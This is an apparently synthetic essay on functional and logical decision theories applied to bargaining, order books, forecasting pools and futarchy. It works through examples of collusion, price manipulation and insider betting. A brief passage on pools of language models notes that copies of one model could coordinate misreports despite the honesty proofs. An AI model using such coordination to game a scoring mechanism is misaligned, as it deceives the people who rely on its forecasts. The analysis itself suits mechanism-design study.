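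In Schwarz's case Procreation, FDT evaluates a policy from an even earlier point, before the agent exists. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he believes that his father followed FDT in the same situation. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist. He values existing, so FDT recommends that he have children and be miserable. One could object that FDT should evaluate the policy from a time when he already existed, but it needs a rule for choosing that time that doesn't depend on which answer looks better.

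A badly chosen prior can also let swindlers exploit the agent. Anyone can ask for $100 and claim that he would have paid $10,000 if a coin had landed differently. Let t be the share of such people who are honest and can predict her perfectly. The liars always say that the coin landed heads, so paying is worth

t × $4,950 − (1 − t) × $100,

which is positive if t is above about 2%. At that point, about 99% of the requests she receives come from liars. If her prior puts t at 3% but only 1% are honest, she loses an average of $49.50 each time she meets one of these people. CDT and EDT agents who don't expect to meet them again are safe from this swindle. An LDT agent can protect herself with a policy of paying only people with a record of paying winners, but only if her prior tells her to expect more honesty from people with such a record.

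### Ignoring evidence altogether

Choosing a policy from the prior is different from trading at the prior's prices, which would be much more dangerous. Consider a dealer who gives an event a 50% probability and sells shares in it at $0.55. A quarter of her customers have read a report that changes the probability to either 80% or 20%, with equal chances, and buy or sell accordingly. The rest buy or sell at random. When someone buys from her, the probability of the event is

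0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 57.5%.

If the trader ignores the information in the order, she expects to earn 5 cents per share but loses 2.5 cents on average, because the better-informed customers win more from her than the others lose to her.

An updateless dealer avoids this mistake. She can calculate from the prior that the policy "sell to anyone at $0.55" loses money, because informed customers buy more often when the event is likely. So she asks for more than $0.575, as a dealer who updates on each order would.

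### The rock that demands $9

*LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* proves that no agent does best in every problem, whatever decision theory it uses. The proof uses a game in which two players each name a whole number of dollars, at least $1. If the numbers add up to $10 or less, both players get what they named. Otherwise, they get nothing. Two traders are in much the same position when they could gain $10 from a deal but must first agree on how to split it.

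Suppose one player is a rock with "$9" painted on it. Any agent either always names $1 against the rock or sometimes names more.

If X always names $1, the rock gets $9 when it plays against X. When X plays against a copy of itself, both get the same average payoff, which can't be more than $5. The rock therefore does better than X at playing against X.

If X sometimes names more than $1, it averages less than $1 against the rock, because it gets nothing whenever it names more. Another rock with "$1" painted on it would do better than X in the same problem, because it would always get $1.

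X never ends up with less than it started with, so by the standard used for the other bets, it has only forgone a gain. Some commenters also object that the first problem is unfair, because the opponent gives $9 to a natural rock but not to an agent that has turned itself into one. The post's author replies that playing against a copy of oneself is a reasonable problem, and that the best theory should be able to handle it.

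*How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* describes a method, taken from a work of fiction by Yudkowsky, for limiting what the rock can win. The agent considers $5 each to be fair. When the other player demands more, she accepts with a probability that leaves him slightly less than $5 on average. She accepts a demand for $6 just under 5/6 of the time, and a demand for $9 just under 5/9 of the time, so nobody gains by imitating the rock.

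She pays for this by averaging about $0.56 against a real rock instead of the $1 she could have had. The proof therefore still applies to her, through its second case. But if she always accepted $1, people who could predict this would all demand $9. Suppose that a fraction f of the players she meets are rocks that demand $9 whatever she does, and the rest choose the demand that pays them best. Randomised refusal earns her about

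(1 − f) × $5 + f × $0.56,

which is more than $1 as long as f is below 90%.

She needs to change the rule if the other player can make a second offer. He could demand $9 and, if she refused, propose an even split. He would then average 5/9 × $9 + 4/9 × $5 = $7.22, and she would average only $2.78. To remove his incentive to start with $9, she has to reject that first demand every time. She could then lose good deals with people who improve their offers for honest reasons, such as learning that the goods are worth more than they thought.

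A deeper objection is that the other player can reason the same way. She adopts a policy of refusing unfair demands to deter him from making them, but he can adopt a policy of making them anyway so that she gives in. One commenter argues that being updateless doesn't settle which player should adapt to the other. Another asks whether anyone can derive the randomised rule from a formal version of LDT, and someone replies that Yudkowsky considered this an open problem as of about a year earlier.

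## Correlated traders in order books and forecasting pools

A trader on an exchange deals with many people at once, some of whom may reason as she does. Their orders then tend to match hers, which affects the price she pays. Whether she gains from this depends on how the market sets prices and who supplies the money.

### Where the profit comes from

On an order book, whatever one trader wins another loses, and that alone can prevent trading. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2009) describes the no-trade theorem, under which rational, risk-neutral traders with the same prior won't trade at all in a market without a subsidy, even if they later receive very different information.

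Suppose Ann has read a report that puts the probability of an event at either 80% or 20%. Ben knows only that these are equally likely, so he values a share at $0.50. Ann offers to sell him one for $0.45. She would make that offer only if the report had given 20%, so Ben now values the share at $0.20 and refuses. Ann won't accept less than $0.20, so no price would give both of them an expected profit.

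The theorem limits LDT traders too. If two of them choose policies from the same prior, their expected profits sum to zero whatever policies they choose, and each can guarantee zero by never trading. So one trader can expect a profit only if the other accepts an expected loss. Threats don't help, because the threatened trader can always refuse to trade.

The money therefore has to come from someone else. Chen and colleagues describe how it can come from "noise traders", who trade without good information and lose to the others on average, or from a sponsor who subsidises the market, for example through an automated market maker. People with different priors may also trade, each expecting to win, but at least one of them is then wrong about the odds.

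### Ten buyers who reason alike

In economists' textbook Cournot model, several firms each decide how much to produce, and the more they produce in total, the lower the price they all receive. The same mathematics works for buyers on an exchange, whose orders push the price up. Suppose every informed trader knows that a share is worth $0.80. Uninformed sellers will supply Q shares at a price of $0.50 + $0.001 × Q, and everyone pays that price for every share. A trader who orders q shares earns

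q × ($0.30 − $0.001 × Q).

A CDT trader takes the other orders as fixed. If the others order R shares in total, he does best by ordering (300 − R)/2, half the remaining shares it would take to raise the price to $0.80. If ten such traders each order q shares, R is 9q, so q = (300 − 9q)/2, or about 27.3 shares. The price is then about $0.773, and each trader earns about $0.74. In general, each of n independent traders buys 300/(n + 1) shares and earns $90/(n + 1)².

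Now suppose the ten are LDT traders who know that they reason alike. When one of them supposes that her procedure outputs q, she supposes that all ten order q, so she expects to earn

q × ($0.30 − $0.001 × 10q).

Each trader's profit is highest when she orders q = 15 shares. Together the traders buy 150 shares at $0.65, and each earns 15 × $0.15 = $2.25. An EDT trader would also order 15 shares. The traders don't need to talk or share their winnings, since each is maximising her own profit.

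The sellers lose $22.50 in total to the LDT traders, compared with $7.44 to the independent traders, even though they sell the LDT traders fewer shares. Here the traders' similarity lets them take more money from the sellers, whereas similarity among CDT agents let a bookmaker profit from the crowd.

A CDT trader who expected the other nine to order 15 shares each would order 82.5 and expect to earn $6.81. The LDT trader doesn't try this, because she believes the other nine would do the same. If she is wrong, and they are CDT traders who foresee her order of 15 shares, they buy 28.5 each and the price rises to about $0.77. She still makes a profit, but it is $0.43 rather than the $0.74 she would have made by reasoning as they do.

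The advantage of buying less also depends on everyone paying the same price, as in an auction that matches all orders at once. On many exchanges, a buyer pays the price each seller has already posted. If sellers have posted one share at every tenth of a cent from $0.50 upwards, the traders can buy all 300 shares offered below $0.80 and earn about $45 between them. Ordering fewer would only leave profitable shares unsold. Correlated and independent traders make the same total, although they may compete to buy the cheapest shares first.

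### Outsiders and the merger paradox

The LDT traders did well because nobody else was buying. Suppose instead that the auction has eleven informed traders, five who reason alike and six outsiders. If all eleven acted independently, each would earn $90/12² = $0.625.

If the five act as a block, the market in effect has seven buyers. Suppose the block and each outsider choose the best order given what the others order. Each of the seven then buys 300/8 = 37.5 shares and earns $90/8² = $1.41. The block's members split their $1.41 five ways, getting $0.28 each. They order fewer shares to keep the price down, but the outsiders buy more at the lower price.

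Economists call this the merger paradox, because firms that merge can earn less than they did as competitors. Here a block of nine out of eleven would only break even, and a block would need ten members to gain. Each member of a block of ten would earn $1.00, while the one outsider would earn $10.

The result changes if the outsiders predict the block's order and adapt to it. If the block orders B shares, each outsider does best by ordering (300 − B)/7, and the block earns

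B × $0.001 × (300 − B)/7.

The block's profit is highest at B = 150, at $3.21, or about $0.64 per member. The outsiders see that the block will buy a lot whatever they do, so they buy less.

| | Each of the five buys | Each outsider buys | Price | Each of the five earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven independent | 25 | 25 | $0.775 | $0.625 | $0.625 |
| Block, all sides best-respond | 7.5 | 37.5 | $0.763 | $0.28 | $1.41 |
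| Block, outsiders predict and adapt | 30 | 21.4 | $0.779 | $0.64 | $0.46 |

The last row fits LDT's reasoning when the outsiders have an accurate model of how the five decide. An LDT trader then treats the outsiders' orders as depending on her output, as she treats the predictor's choice in Newcomb's problem. She can't do worse than she would trading independently, because the five could always order the 125 shares they would have bought separately, and the outsiders would respond with 25 each.

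CDT traders bound together by a contract wouldn't get this result just because the outsiders can predict their order. If the outsiders have already made their predictions, the group treats the outsiders' orders as fixed. If it expects them to order 225 shares, it orders 37.5, as they predicted. It could avoid this by publicly committing to buy 150 shares before the outsiders made their predictions.

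The middle row applies to LDT traders if the outsiders' orders don't depend on how the five reason. For example, the outsiders might have read an economics textbook and assumed that any block will buy 37.5 shares. The five then face 225 shares of outside orders however they decide. Their best order is 37.5, and they would have been better off if fewer of them had been known to think alike. They still make a profit, so nobody has exploited them.

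If the six outsiders are LDT traders who form a second block, it isn't clear which block should adapt to the other. If one block buys 150 shares and the other responds by buying 75, the first earns $11.25 and the second earns $5.63. If both insist on buying 150, the price reaches $0.80 and neither earns anything. Each block is trying to make the other give in, and LDT has no agreed solution to this problem. If the two blocks also reasoned like each other, each would buy 75 shares and earn $11.25.

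### An automated market maker

Holding back doesn't help against the most widely studied automated market maker, the economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule. A trader can move the market's probability from an old value to a new one. If the event happens, she receives

b × ln(new probability / old probability),

and if it doesn't, the same formula applies to the probabilities of its not happening. A negative result means that she pays. The constant b sets how many shares it takes to move the price.

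If b = $100, the starting price is $0.50, and all the traders think the event is 80% likely, one of them can move the price to $0.80 by buying about 139 shares for $91.63. She gains $47.00 if the event happens and loses what she paid if it doesn't, so her expected profit is $19.27. Two traders could instead split the move, with the first stopping at $0.65.

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Average |
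|---|---|---|---|
| First trader, $0.50 to $0.65 | +$26.24 | −$35.67 | +$13.86 |
| Second trader, $0.65 to $0.80 | +$20.76 | −$55.96 | +$5.42 |
| Together | +$47.00 | −$91.63 | +$19.27 |

The $0.65 cancels out because, when traders follow one another without outsiders in between, their total payoff depends only on the first and last prices. The average total is highest when the last price is $0.80, the price a trader acting alone would leave. A block of LDT traders therefore makes the same total as a series of CDT traders. Chen and colleagues also give the sponsor's maximum loss on a yes-or-no event, which is b × ln(2), or $69.31.

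The order of trading still determines who gets the money. Chen and colleagues note that if everyone has the same information, the market becomes a race to trade on it first. The first LDT trader to arrive takes the whole $19.27.

Correlated traders do need to take each other into account if they send their orders at the same time. If ten of them each ordered 139 shares without setting a maximum price, they would push the price above $0.99999 and together lose about $208 on average. A trader who knew about the others would be making a mistake under any decision theory if she placed such an order. She could avoid it by setting a maximum price of $0.80.

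Traders who have different information and act independently can have a reason to hide what they know. Suppose an event happens only if two fair coins both landed heads. Ann has seen one coin and Ben the other, and the price starts at $0.25. Ann may trade first, then Ben, then Ann again. If she trades honestly at her first chance, she averages $21.58 and Ben averages $34.66. If she always waits until Ben has revealed his coin, these averages are swapped, so she gains $13.08 at his expense and their total stays the same.

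Chen and colleagues prove that honest trading is not an equilibrium in finite markets where the traders' signals are independent of each other, as these coins are. Honest trading is the only equilibrium when the signals are independent given the truth, as when customers each report whether their own item from the same batch broke. *Bluffing and Strategic Reticence in Prediction Markets* found that traders in a dynamic parimutuel market, where the winners split all the money staked, may hold back if they expect better-informed people to trade later.

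Traders who share an account have no reason to hide information from each other. Neither do two selfish LDT traders who reason alike and choose a policy before learning which of them will trade last. Each expects half of their combined profit, so both want the final price to reflect everything they know. If there is any chance the market will close early, they will trade honestly at once. Correlation can therefore make the price more informative without increasing what the sponsor might lose.

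A group of traders can make extra money by coordinating if outsiders trade between its members' trades. In *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, Chun and Shachter (2012) show that the group can guarantee itself a gain if its members disagree and the outsiders' trades don't depend on theirs. They call these conditions rather strong. Suppose that two members believe 80% and 40%, and that an outsider returns the price to $0.50 between their trades. With b = $100, their combined payoff is $18.40 higher in either outcome if both move the price to about $0.62 instead of to their own beliefs. Members with the same belief gain nothing by coordinating, since each already does best by moving the price to that belief.

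### Forecasting pools

In a forecasting pool, people report probabilities instead of placing orders, and the organiser pays them according to their accuracy. A common score is 1 minus the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A report of 0.8 scores 0.96 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. This score is "strictly proper", meaning that a forecaster maximises her expected score only by reporting the probability she believes.

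Suppose the pool pays each of three forecasters her own score minus the average score of the other two. These payments always sum to zero, so the pool needs no sponsor. The first two believe 0.8 and 0.4. If S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the three scores, the first two together receive

(S₁ + S₂)/2 − S₃.

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Scores if they report 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.96 + 0.64 = 1.60 | 0.36 + 0.84 = 1.20 |
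| Scores if both report 0.6 | 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 | 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28 |
| What the pair gains by switching | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The pair gains 0.04 in either outcome and the third forecaster loses 0.04, whatever she reports. Nobody has learned anything new about the event.

Chun and Shachter prove that forecasters who disagree about a yes-or-no event can always do this if each receives a strictly proper score. It also works in self-financed pools like this one, as long as the group has at least two members and someone outside it to take money from. The gain grows with the square of the disagreement, so two people who believe 0.2 and 0.8 gain nine times as much by both reporting 0.5 as two who believe 0.4 and 0.6. In a large self-financed pool, a group can expect to gain the most when its members have placed half of the wagers, because a larger group has fewer people to take money from.

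If a sponsor pays each forecaster's score directly, the sponsor bears the cost and nobody has to be left out. *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which three people believe the probability of rain is 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. If all three report 0.4, the sponsor pays them 8 cents more in total, whether or not it rains, and their reports hide the fact that they disagree.

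### What the pair must know about each other

Freeman and colleagues assume that colluders know each other, can tell each other their beliefs and can transfer money. Forecasters using LDT could coordinate without discussing the plan. If each knows that the other reasons the same way, each can suppose that their own procedure outputs "report our average" and expect the other to do the same. Neither can guarantee the gain alone. If only the first switches from 0.8 to 0.6, the pair loses 0.06 if the event happens and gains 0.14 if it doesn't.

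But she can't infer what he believes from the fact that they reason similarly. They need to know their average closely enough to choose a common report between about 0.553 and 0.632, the range in which they gain in either outcome. They also have to choose numbers that are the same or close enough, which is easier if both follow the same procedure.

The forecasters also need a reason to care about their combined winnings. Each expects, by their own belief, to be 0.10 worse off if both report 0.6 than if both are honest. A selfish LDT forecaster who chooses after forming her belief therefore refuses to report 0.6, even if she is certain that the second forecaster will copy her. She expects him to gain 0.14 if both switch from honest reports to 0.6, so if she values his winnings at m times her own, she agrees only if m is above about 0.71.

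The two can solve this by agreeing to share the money. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) describes an agreement in which each member receives what she would have earned if everyone had been honest, plus an equal share of the extra money. Each of the two is then certain to be 0.02 better off. But to calculate the transfers, they have to establish afterwards what each really believed.

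It is also odd that they still disagree. If they started with the same prior and learned each other's probabilities, each would ordinarily treat the other's as evidence and they would end up agreeing, which would remove the gain from averaging. Copies with the same evidence can coordinate perfectly, but they have no disagreement to profit from. So the scheme suits people who are similar enough to predict each other's decisions but who don't defer to each other's beliefs.

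A business can make the same profit without any logical correlation. Chun and Shachter describe a web portal that collects people's forecasts and pays each person what their forecast would have earned in the pool. The portal enters the average forecast instead and keeps the difference. In the example above, it makes 0.04 whatever the outcome, without knowing anything about the event, and its two customers may never find out that they formed a group.

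The third forecaster can also use the scheme against the other two. If she predicts that they will report 0.8 and 0.4, she can report 0.6. She then scores 0.84 to their average of 0.80 if the event happens, and 0.64 to their average of 0.60 if it doesn't, so she earns 0.04 either way. The other two lose 0.04 between them, although each expects to gain 0.10 by their own belief. They can prevent this by both reporting 0.6, but only if they know enough about each other. Otherwise, LDT forecasters are as exposed as anyone else whose reports can be predicted.

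### Payment rules that block sure gains

With two forecasters, the organiser can pay each one her own score minus the other's, so their total payment is zero whatever they report. The same rule can be used for advisers. With three or more forecasters, a rule also has to stop smaller groups within the pool from gaining by coordinating their reports, and Chun and Shachter doubted that a strictly proper rule could do this.

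Freeman and colleagues found a payment rule that works if nobody may report a probability too close to 0 or 1. A group's total payment then depends only on the sum of its members' reports, and changing that sum always lowers the total in one of the two outcomes. But the payments can be enormous, and they estimate around $10 trillion for five forecasters reporting between 0.1 and 0.9. The organiser could scale all the payments down, but forecasters whose reports average close to 0.5 would then earn almost nothing whatever they reported.

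Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, removed the limit on reports. With m forecasters, each receives

s(own report) − (m − 1)² × s(average of the others' reports) + α × (average probability the others gave to what happened).

Here, s is a squared-error score, and α is a constant that must be negative or large. The first two terms remove the benefit of averaging. If the forecasters who believe 0.8 and 0.4 both report 0.6, their own scores improve, but each also increases the other's penalty, and the two effects cancel exactly. The last term ensures that if they change their average report, they lose money in at least one outcome. The payments no longer sum to zero, so someone has to fund the pool.

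This stops any group from guaranteeing itself a gain, but groups can still raise their expected payments by lying. Neyman gives an example in which everyone believes the event has a probability of 0.5. With three forecasters, α just below zero and s equal to minus twice the squared error, each earns about 1.5 by reporting honestly. If they all report 1, each expects about 3, because each gets almost nothing if the event happens and about 6 if it doesn't.

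Human colluders need an agreement to coordinate their misreports, but LDT forecasters don't if they have the same evidence and know that they reason alike. They also don't need to share money, because each expects to earn more individually. A CDT forecaster reports honestly under the same rule because he takes the others' reports as fixed. The definition of "strictly proper" also treats those reports as fixed, so a strictly proper rule doesn't guarantee honesty from a forecaster whose reasoning also determines what the others report.

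The result can be worse than an exaggerated forecast. If three identical forecasters all report x, and α is close enough to zero to ignore, each receives

6 × (1 − x)² if the event happens
6 × x² if it doesn't.

The rule pays them more the more wrong they are. If they believe 0.8, each earns an average of 0.96 by reporting honestly and 4.80 by reporting 0, so LDT forecasters would report that a likely event is impossible. With α = 16, the smallest positive value the rule allows for three forecasters, each earns an average of 14.00 by reporting 1, 11.84 by reporting honestly and 8.00 by reporting 0, so they would exaggerate in the right direction. An organiser who suspects that the forecasters are copies should choose the large α or a different rule.

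The ordinary pool works better with copies. If several identical forecasters compete against at least one outsider whose report doesn't depend on theirs, they all do best by reporting honestly, because a more accurate common report increases their lead over the outsider. Freeman and colleagues' median rule, which pays everyone the score of the median report, also works. If all the forecasters report the same number, they do best by reporting their true belief. No group can guarantee itself a gain, because it can change the payments only by changing the median, which always lowers the group's total payment in one outcome.

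The median rule gives forecasters weaker incentives, though. Honesty never hurts them, but it often makes no difference, because a single report may not change the median. The rule also pays careless forecasters as much as careful ones. Freeman and colleagues therefore pay forecasters mainly for reporting a probability on the correct side of 0.5, and add a small fraction of the median's score. With three forecasters, for example, the organiser could pay $1 to each one on the correct side, plus a quarter of the median's score to everyone. If that fraction were too large, groups could again guarantee themselves a gain.

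Neyman leaves open whether any strictly proper rule can stop groups from raising their expected payments. In September 2024, Edwards announced a randomised solution in *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage*, but withdrew the paper that November.

*Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026) proposes a pool in which each language model chooses how much to stake on its forecast. The pool compares each model's score with a baseline calculated from the other models' reports and stakes, then subtracts a charge that grows with the square of the model's stake. One version prevents any single forecaster from guaranteeing itself a profit, for example by reporting an average of the others' forecasts, but it doesn't rule out guaranteed profits for a group. The paper also proves that honesty is each model's best strategy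 whatever the others report, but the proof relies on the baseline staying the same when a model changes its report. Copies of one model that reasoned as LDT recommends would expect the baseline to change too, so the proof doesn't cover them.

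## Markets on the trader's own decisions

A market can be about something one of its traders controls. That trader can change the event being bet on, while the traders in an order book or a forecasting pool can change only the price.

Suppose a share pays $1 if Nora moves to Lisbon by June, and it trades at $0.30. She doesn't much mind where she lives. She buys 100 shares for $30, moves, and collects $100. The people who sold to her lose $70 between them. She would have made only $30 by buying 100 "stays" shares at $0.70 and staying, so she earns more by choosing the outcome with the lower price. If she trades with an automated market maker, its sponsor loses the money instead. Under Hanson's scoring rule with b = $100 and a starting price of $0.50, the sponsor can lose at most $69.31, and Nora can win almost all of that whether she moves or stays.

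CDT, EDT and LDT all recommend taking this money, because under each theory the probability that the share pays out is close to 1 if she buys it and then moves. Demski's Dutch book also used bets on the trader's own acts, but its bookie profited from the trader's uncertainty about those acts.

Her profit almost disappears when other people can tell what she will do. Suppose moving is worth $500 to her and people are offering only 200 shares. She would make less than $200 by betting that she will stay, so she will move whatever the price is. Traders who know this bid the price of a share that pays if she moves up to about $0.99, which leaves her a profit of about a cent per share.

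If she is indifferent between moving and staying, no price can be an accurate forecast of her choice, since she will buy whichever share is cheaper and then act to make it pay out. Anyone who trades with her at $0.50 loses $0.50 per share, even though that price might be right on average if people like her moved half the time. A dealer who understands this asks nearly $1 for "moves" and nearly $1 for "stays". LDT doesn't get her better terms. If the dealer can model her, he will refuse any trade that her policy would turn into a loss for him.

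### A public bet and a hidden one

She might do better by misleading people about her plans. Suppose she publicly buys 1,000 shares in "Nora goes running on Monday" at an average of $0.90. People conclude that she has taken up running, and the price of "Nora goes running on Tuesday" rises to $0.85. A friend then quietly buys 500 shares in "no run on Tuesday" for her at $0.15. She runs on Monday, which makes her $100, and stays home on Tuesday, which makes her $425.

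The other traders lose $525, mostly because they took the public bet as a sign of a lasting habit. Once they know about the trick, they can infer little about Tuesday from Monday's bet. If "no run on Tuesday" costs $0.80 instead, the hidden bet earns only $100. Traders who suspect a hidden bet may also offer her friend fewer shares. This limits how much she can win, but it leaves a thin market whose price is less informative about what she will do.

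Nora could promise not to trade. Suppose people are 90% sure she will keep her promise, and think there is an 80% chance that an honest Nora would run. If she is dishonest, she will secretly take the other side of their trades and act to win. A buyer values the share at 0.9 × $0.80 + 0.1 × $0 = $0.72, and a seller values it at 0.9 × $0.80 + 0.1 × $1 = $0.82. No one will trade between those prices. The 10-cent gap equals the probability that she is dishonest, so the forecast is still usable if people mostly trust her.

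A CDT agent who expected no consequences would break the promise after people had traded. An LDT agent would keep it if she valued an accurate forecast enough and people's trust depended on an accurate model of how she decides. By keeping it, she would give up a trading profit but wouldn't lose money.

### Prices that guide a decision

Hanson has proposed using markets to make decisions, a system he calls futarchy. Voters or shareholders choose a measure of success, such as a company's stock price, and traders bet on how each option would affect it. The organisation then takes the option with the best price, and the exchange refunds all bets on the others.

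Suppose a share costs c and pays $1 if outcome O happens, but the exchange refunds the price if the organisation doesn't take action a. A buyer's expected profit is

P(a) × (P(O given a) − c).

She breaks even when c equals the probability of O given a, which is the probability EDT uses. It can differ from the probability that O would happen if someone made the organisation take the action.

*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) gives an example about the coming American election. There are seven equally likely states of the world, and everyone agrees that the choice of president won't affect whether North Korea launches a nuclear attack. In four of the states, North Korea's leader stays in power. Clinton wins in two of these and Bush in the other two, and North Korea attacks in one of the two states where each candidate wins. In the other three states, rebels overthrow the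 leader and there is no attack. Clinton wins in one of these and Bush in two.

| | Clinton | Bush |
|---|---|---|
| Price of "attack", refunded if the other candidate wins | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Chance of attack if someone made this candidate win | 2/7 | 2/7 |
| The same chance, if Clinton would have prevented the attack in one state that Bush wins | 1/7 | 2/7 |

Voters who wanted to avoid an attack and followed the prices would choose Bush for no good reason. In the last row, choosing him would double the risk. The prices are the same there because the attack that Clinton would have prevented happens when Bush wins, and the exchange then refunds every bet on Clinton.

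Separate markets for each fate of the North Korean leader would solve the problem. If he stays in power, the chance of attack is 1/2 under either candidate, and if he falls, it is zero. Weighting these by 4/7 and 3/7 gives a 2/7 chance of attack under either candidate. But ten such yes-or-no factors would require 1,024 markets per candidate, and traders would have to agree on which factors mattered. A commenter replies that far fewer markets would be enough if most of the factors didn't affect each other.

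Caspar Oesterheld argued in 2017 that futarchy implements EDT. Suppose a firm faces Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate predictor. It sells shares that pay out its winnings, and it refunds bets on the choice it doesn't make. The shares trade at about $900,000 if the firm takes one box and $101,000 if it takes both, so it takes one box. In a comment on a critic's post, Hanson declines to say which kind of conditional probability is right for decisions. He argues only that traders and the decision maker should use the same kind, and that traders will settle on whichever wins their bets.

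### The two coins

*Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, a June 2025 post by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, describes how refunds can distort prices even when the organisation promises to follow those prices. In its example, coin A has a 60% chance of heads on each flip. Coin B always lands the same way, and traders think there is a 59% chance that this is heads. Traders buy shares in each coin landing heads. When the market closes, the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price and refunds all bets on the other.

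Traders should pay more for coin B if they expect someone to find out before the close which way it always lands. If it always lands heads, its price will rise, the organiser will flip it, and buyers will win. If it always lands tails, its price will fall, the organiser won't flip it, and buyers will get their money back. A buyer at price c therefore earns 0.59 × (1 − c) on average and can't lose money, so she will pay almost $1.

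Bolton Bailey set up this market on Manifold, a play-money exchange, and promised to reveal the nature of coin B 24 hours before the close. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, from the exchange's newsletter, traders quickly pushed coin B to about 90%. Another user created derivative markets on the two coins to correct the prices, but the gap remained.

The organiser would still have made a good decision by following the closing prices. He would flip coin B if it always landed heads and coin A otherwise, which gives heads with a probability of 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60 = 83.6%. The 90% price would mislead only someone who read it as coin B's chance of landing heads. Dynomight accepted that the closing prices reflected causation, and proposed a version with a random closing time. Each day, there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes at once and an equal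 chance that the organiser reveals coin B.

The close and the reveal are now equally likely to come first. If the close comes first while coin B has the higher price, the organiser flips it without knowing what it is. If the reveal comes first, bets on coin B settle only if it always lands heads. Its break-even price is therefore

0.59 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59) = $0.74,

and half the time the organiser flips a 59% coin instead of a 60% one. That costs him very little, but he could do much worse. Coin B would trade above $0.60 even if its chance of being the always-heads coin were only 43%.

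Nate Soares objected to Dynomight's argument in the comments. A trader can rely on others to discover what coin B is only while her own bid doesn't decide which coin the organiser flips. Soares concludes that nobody should push an option into first place unless she believes it is better. That is right for someone who knows she is the last to trade. But with a random closing time, a trader who buys coin B at $0.65 and puts it in first place still expects to gain

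0.5 × ($0.59 − $0.65) + 0.5 × 0.59 × $0.35 = $0.07.

Dynomight also proves that no payment rule can make traders always bid their true beliefs if the exchange refunds all bets when the closing price is below some threshold. Two traders may agree about everything that happens when bets settle, but disagree about what would happen if bets were refunded. They will bid the same amount under any such rule, even though they give the outcome different probabilities.

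Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that the coin prices are biased. He attributes the bias to new information that arrives after traders set a price but before someone decides. He recommends announcing a decision just before making it, and allowing trades by people who know what the decision maker knows. If the time of the decision is uncertain, he would run a new market before each possible moment, with "wait" as a third option. This works for the coins because, when no more information can arrive, coin B is worth $0.59 and coin A is worth $0.60.

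Manifold's newsletter agrees that the coin market is flawed but compares the flaw to gerrymandering, which careful design can limit. It also reports a rock-paper-scissors match in which Manifold's traders used conditional prices to choose each move and beat a human opponent 4–3. A player choosing at random would win such a match half the time, so the result is weak evidence for futarchy.

### Who pays when an organisation follows the price

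Critics of futarchy argue that traders can also create a misleading correlation themselves, even if no one reveals outside information. Suppose a company's stock will be worth $110 if the economy is strong and $90 if it is weak, and both are equally likely. The board is considering a marble lobby that would lower the stock's value by $2 a share. Traders expect approval, so they value the stock at $98 given approval. They also believe that the board would reject the lobby only if well-informed traders had bad news about the economy, so they value the stock at $92 given rejection.

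The board follows the prices and builds the lobby. The exchange refunds all bets that were conditional on rejection, so nobody learns that the stock would have been worth $100 on average without the lobby. Traders can keep their mistaken belief about lobbies for years, and the company loses $2 per share each time it builds one.

Informed traders may even benefit from it. Someone with good news about the economy can put all her money into bets that assume approval, because those bets will settle. If approval and rejection were equally likely whatever the state of the economy, she would have to divide her money between the two markets and get half of it back unused. Her profit comes from other traders, but the company bears the cost of the lobby.

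A rich enough trader could correct the prices. If she bought rejection shares until they cost more than $98, the board would reject the lobby, and she would own shares worth $100 on average that had cost her between $92 and just over $98. But other traders might take her purchases as bad news and keep selling to her. If she ran out of money when the price was $97, the exchange would refund everything and she would earn nothing.

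A person who makes a proposal and also trades on it can take money from the organisation more directly. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes online organisations whose tokens work like stock. These organisations approve a proposal if their tokens trade at least 2% higher given approval than given rejection. Someone could ask for $1 million for consulting that nobody needs. If the tokens would be worth $0.98 with the proposal approved and $1.00 with it rejected, he has to keep the approval price at $1.02 by buying from everyone who wants to sell, overpaying by $0.04 per token. If traders sell him 10 million tokens, he loses $400,000 on them but collects $1 million. He makes a profit as long as they sell him fewer than 25 million.

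He can also bet on his own work. Suppose the organisation would pay him $300,000 for a partnership that costs him $180,000 to deliver, and the tokens would be worth $0.99 if he took the money and did nothing. He again keeps the price at $1.02. If traders sell him 4 million tokens, he would lose $120,000 on them by doing nothing. That is less than the cost of the work, so he does nothing. If they sell him 10 million, he would lose $300,000 by doing nothing, so he does the work and the tokens become worth the $1.02 he paid. Traders who sell because they expect him to do nothing therefore profit only if few others do the same.

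### What an LDT decision maker should want from the price

An LDT decision maker wants to know how likely the outcome is, supposing her decision procedure outputs a given action. The conditional price gives her this probability in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor models her procedure, but not in the election, where the link between the winner and an attack comes from events in North Korea. She can't tell from the price which kind of link it reflects.

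It may also leave out things she knows. Dynomight imagines a company whose chair may have decided to ruin the chief executive. Suppose the stock will be worth $100 if he stays and $105 if an ordinary chair dismisses him. It will be worth $80 if the chair dismisses him out of hatred, because she would then go on to damage the company. Traders who see a dismissal would give hatred a probability of 40%, so the stock trades at

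0.6 × $105 + 0.4 × $80 = $95

given dismissal. A chair who knows that she doesn't hate him should dismiss him anyway. EDT agrees, because it uses probabilities given everything she knows. So a decision maker who follows the price may do worse than one who follows EDT.

Hanson would let the chair trade. She could buy the dismissal shares until their price reached $105, which would correct the price and earn her money. But an insider with less interest in the company's success might use the same permission to bet on failure, then profit by choosing the option that fails.

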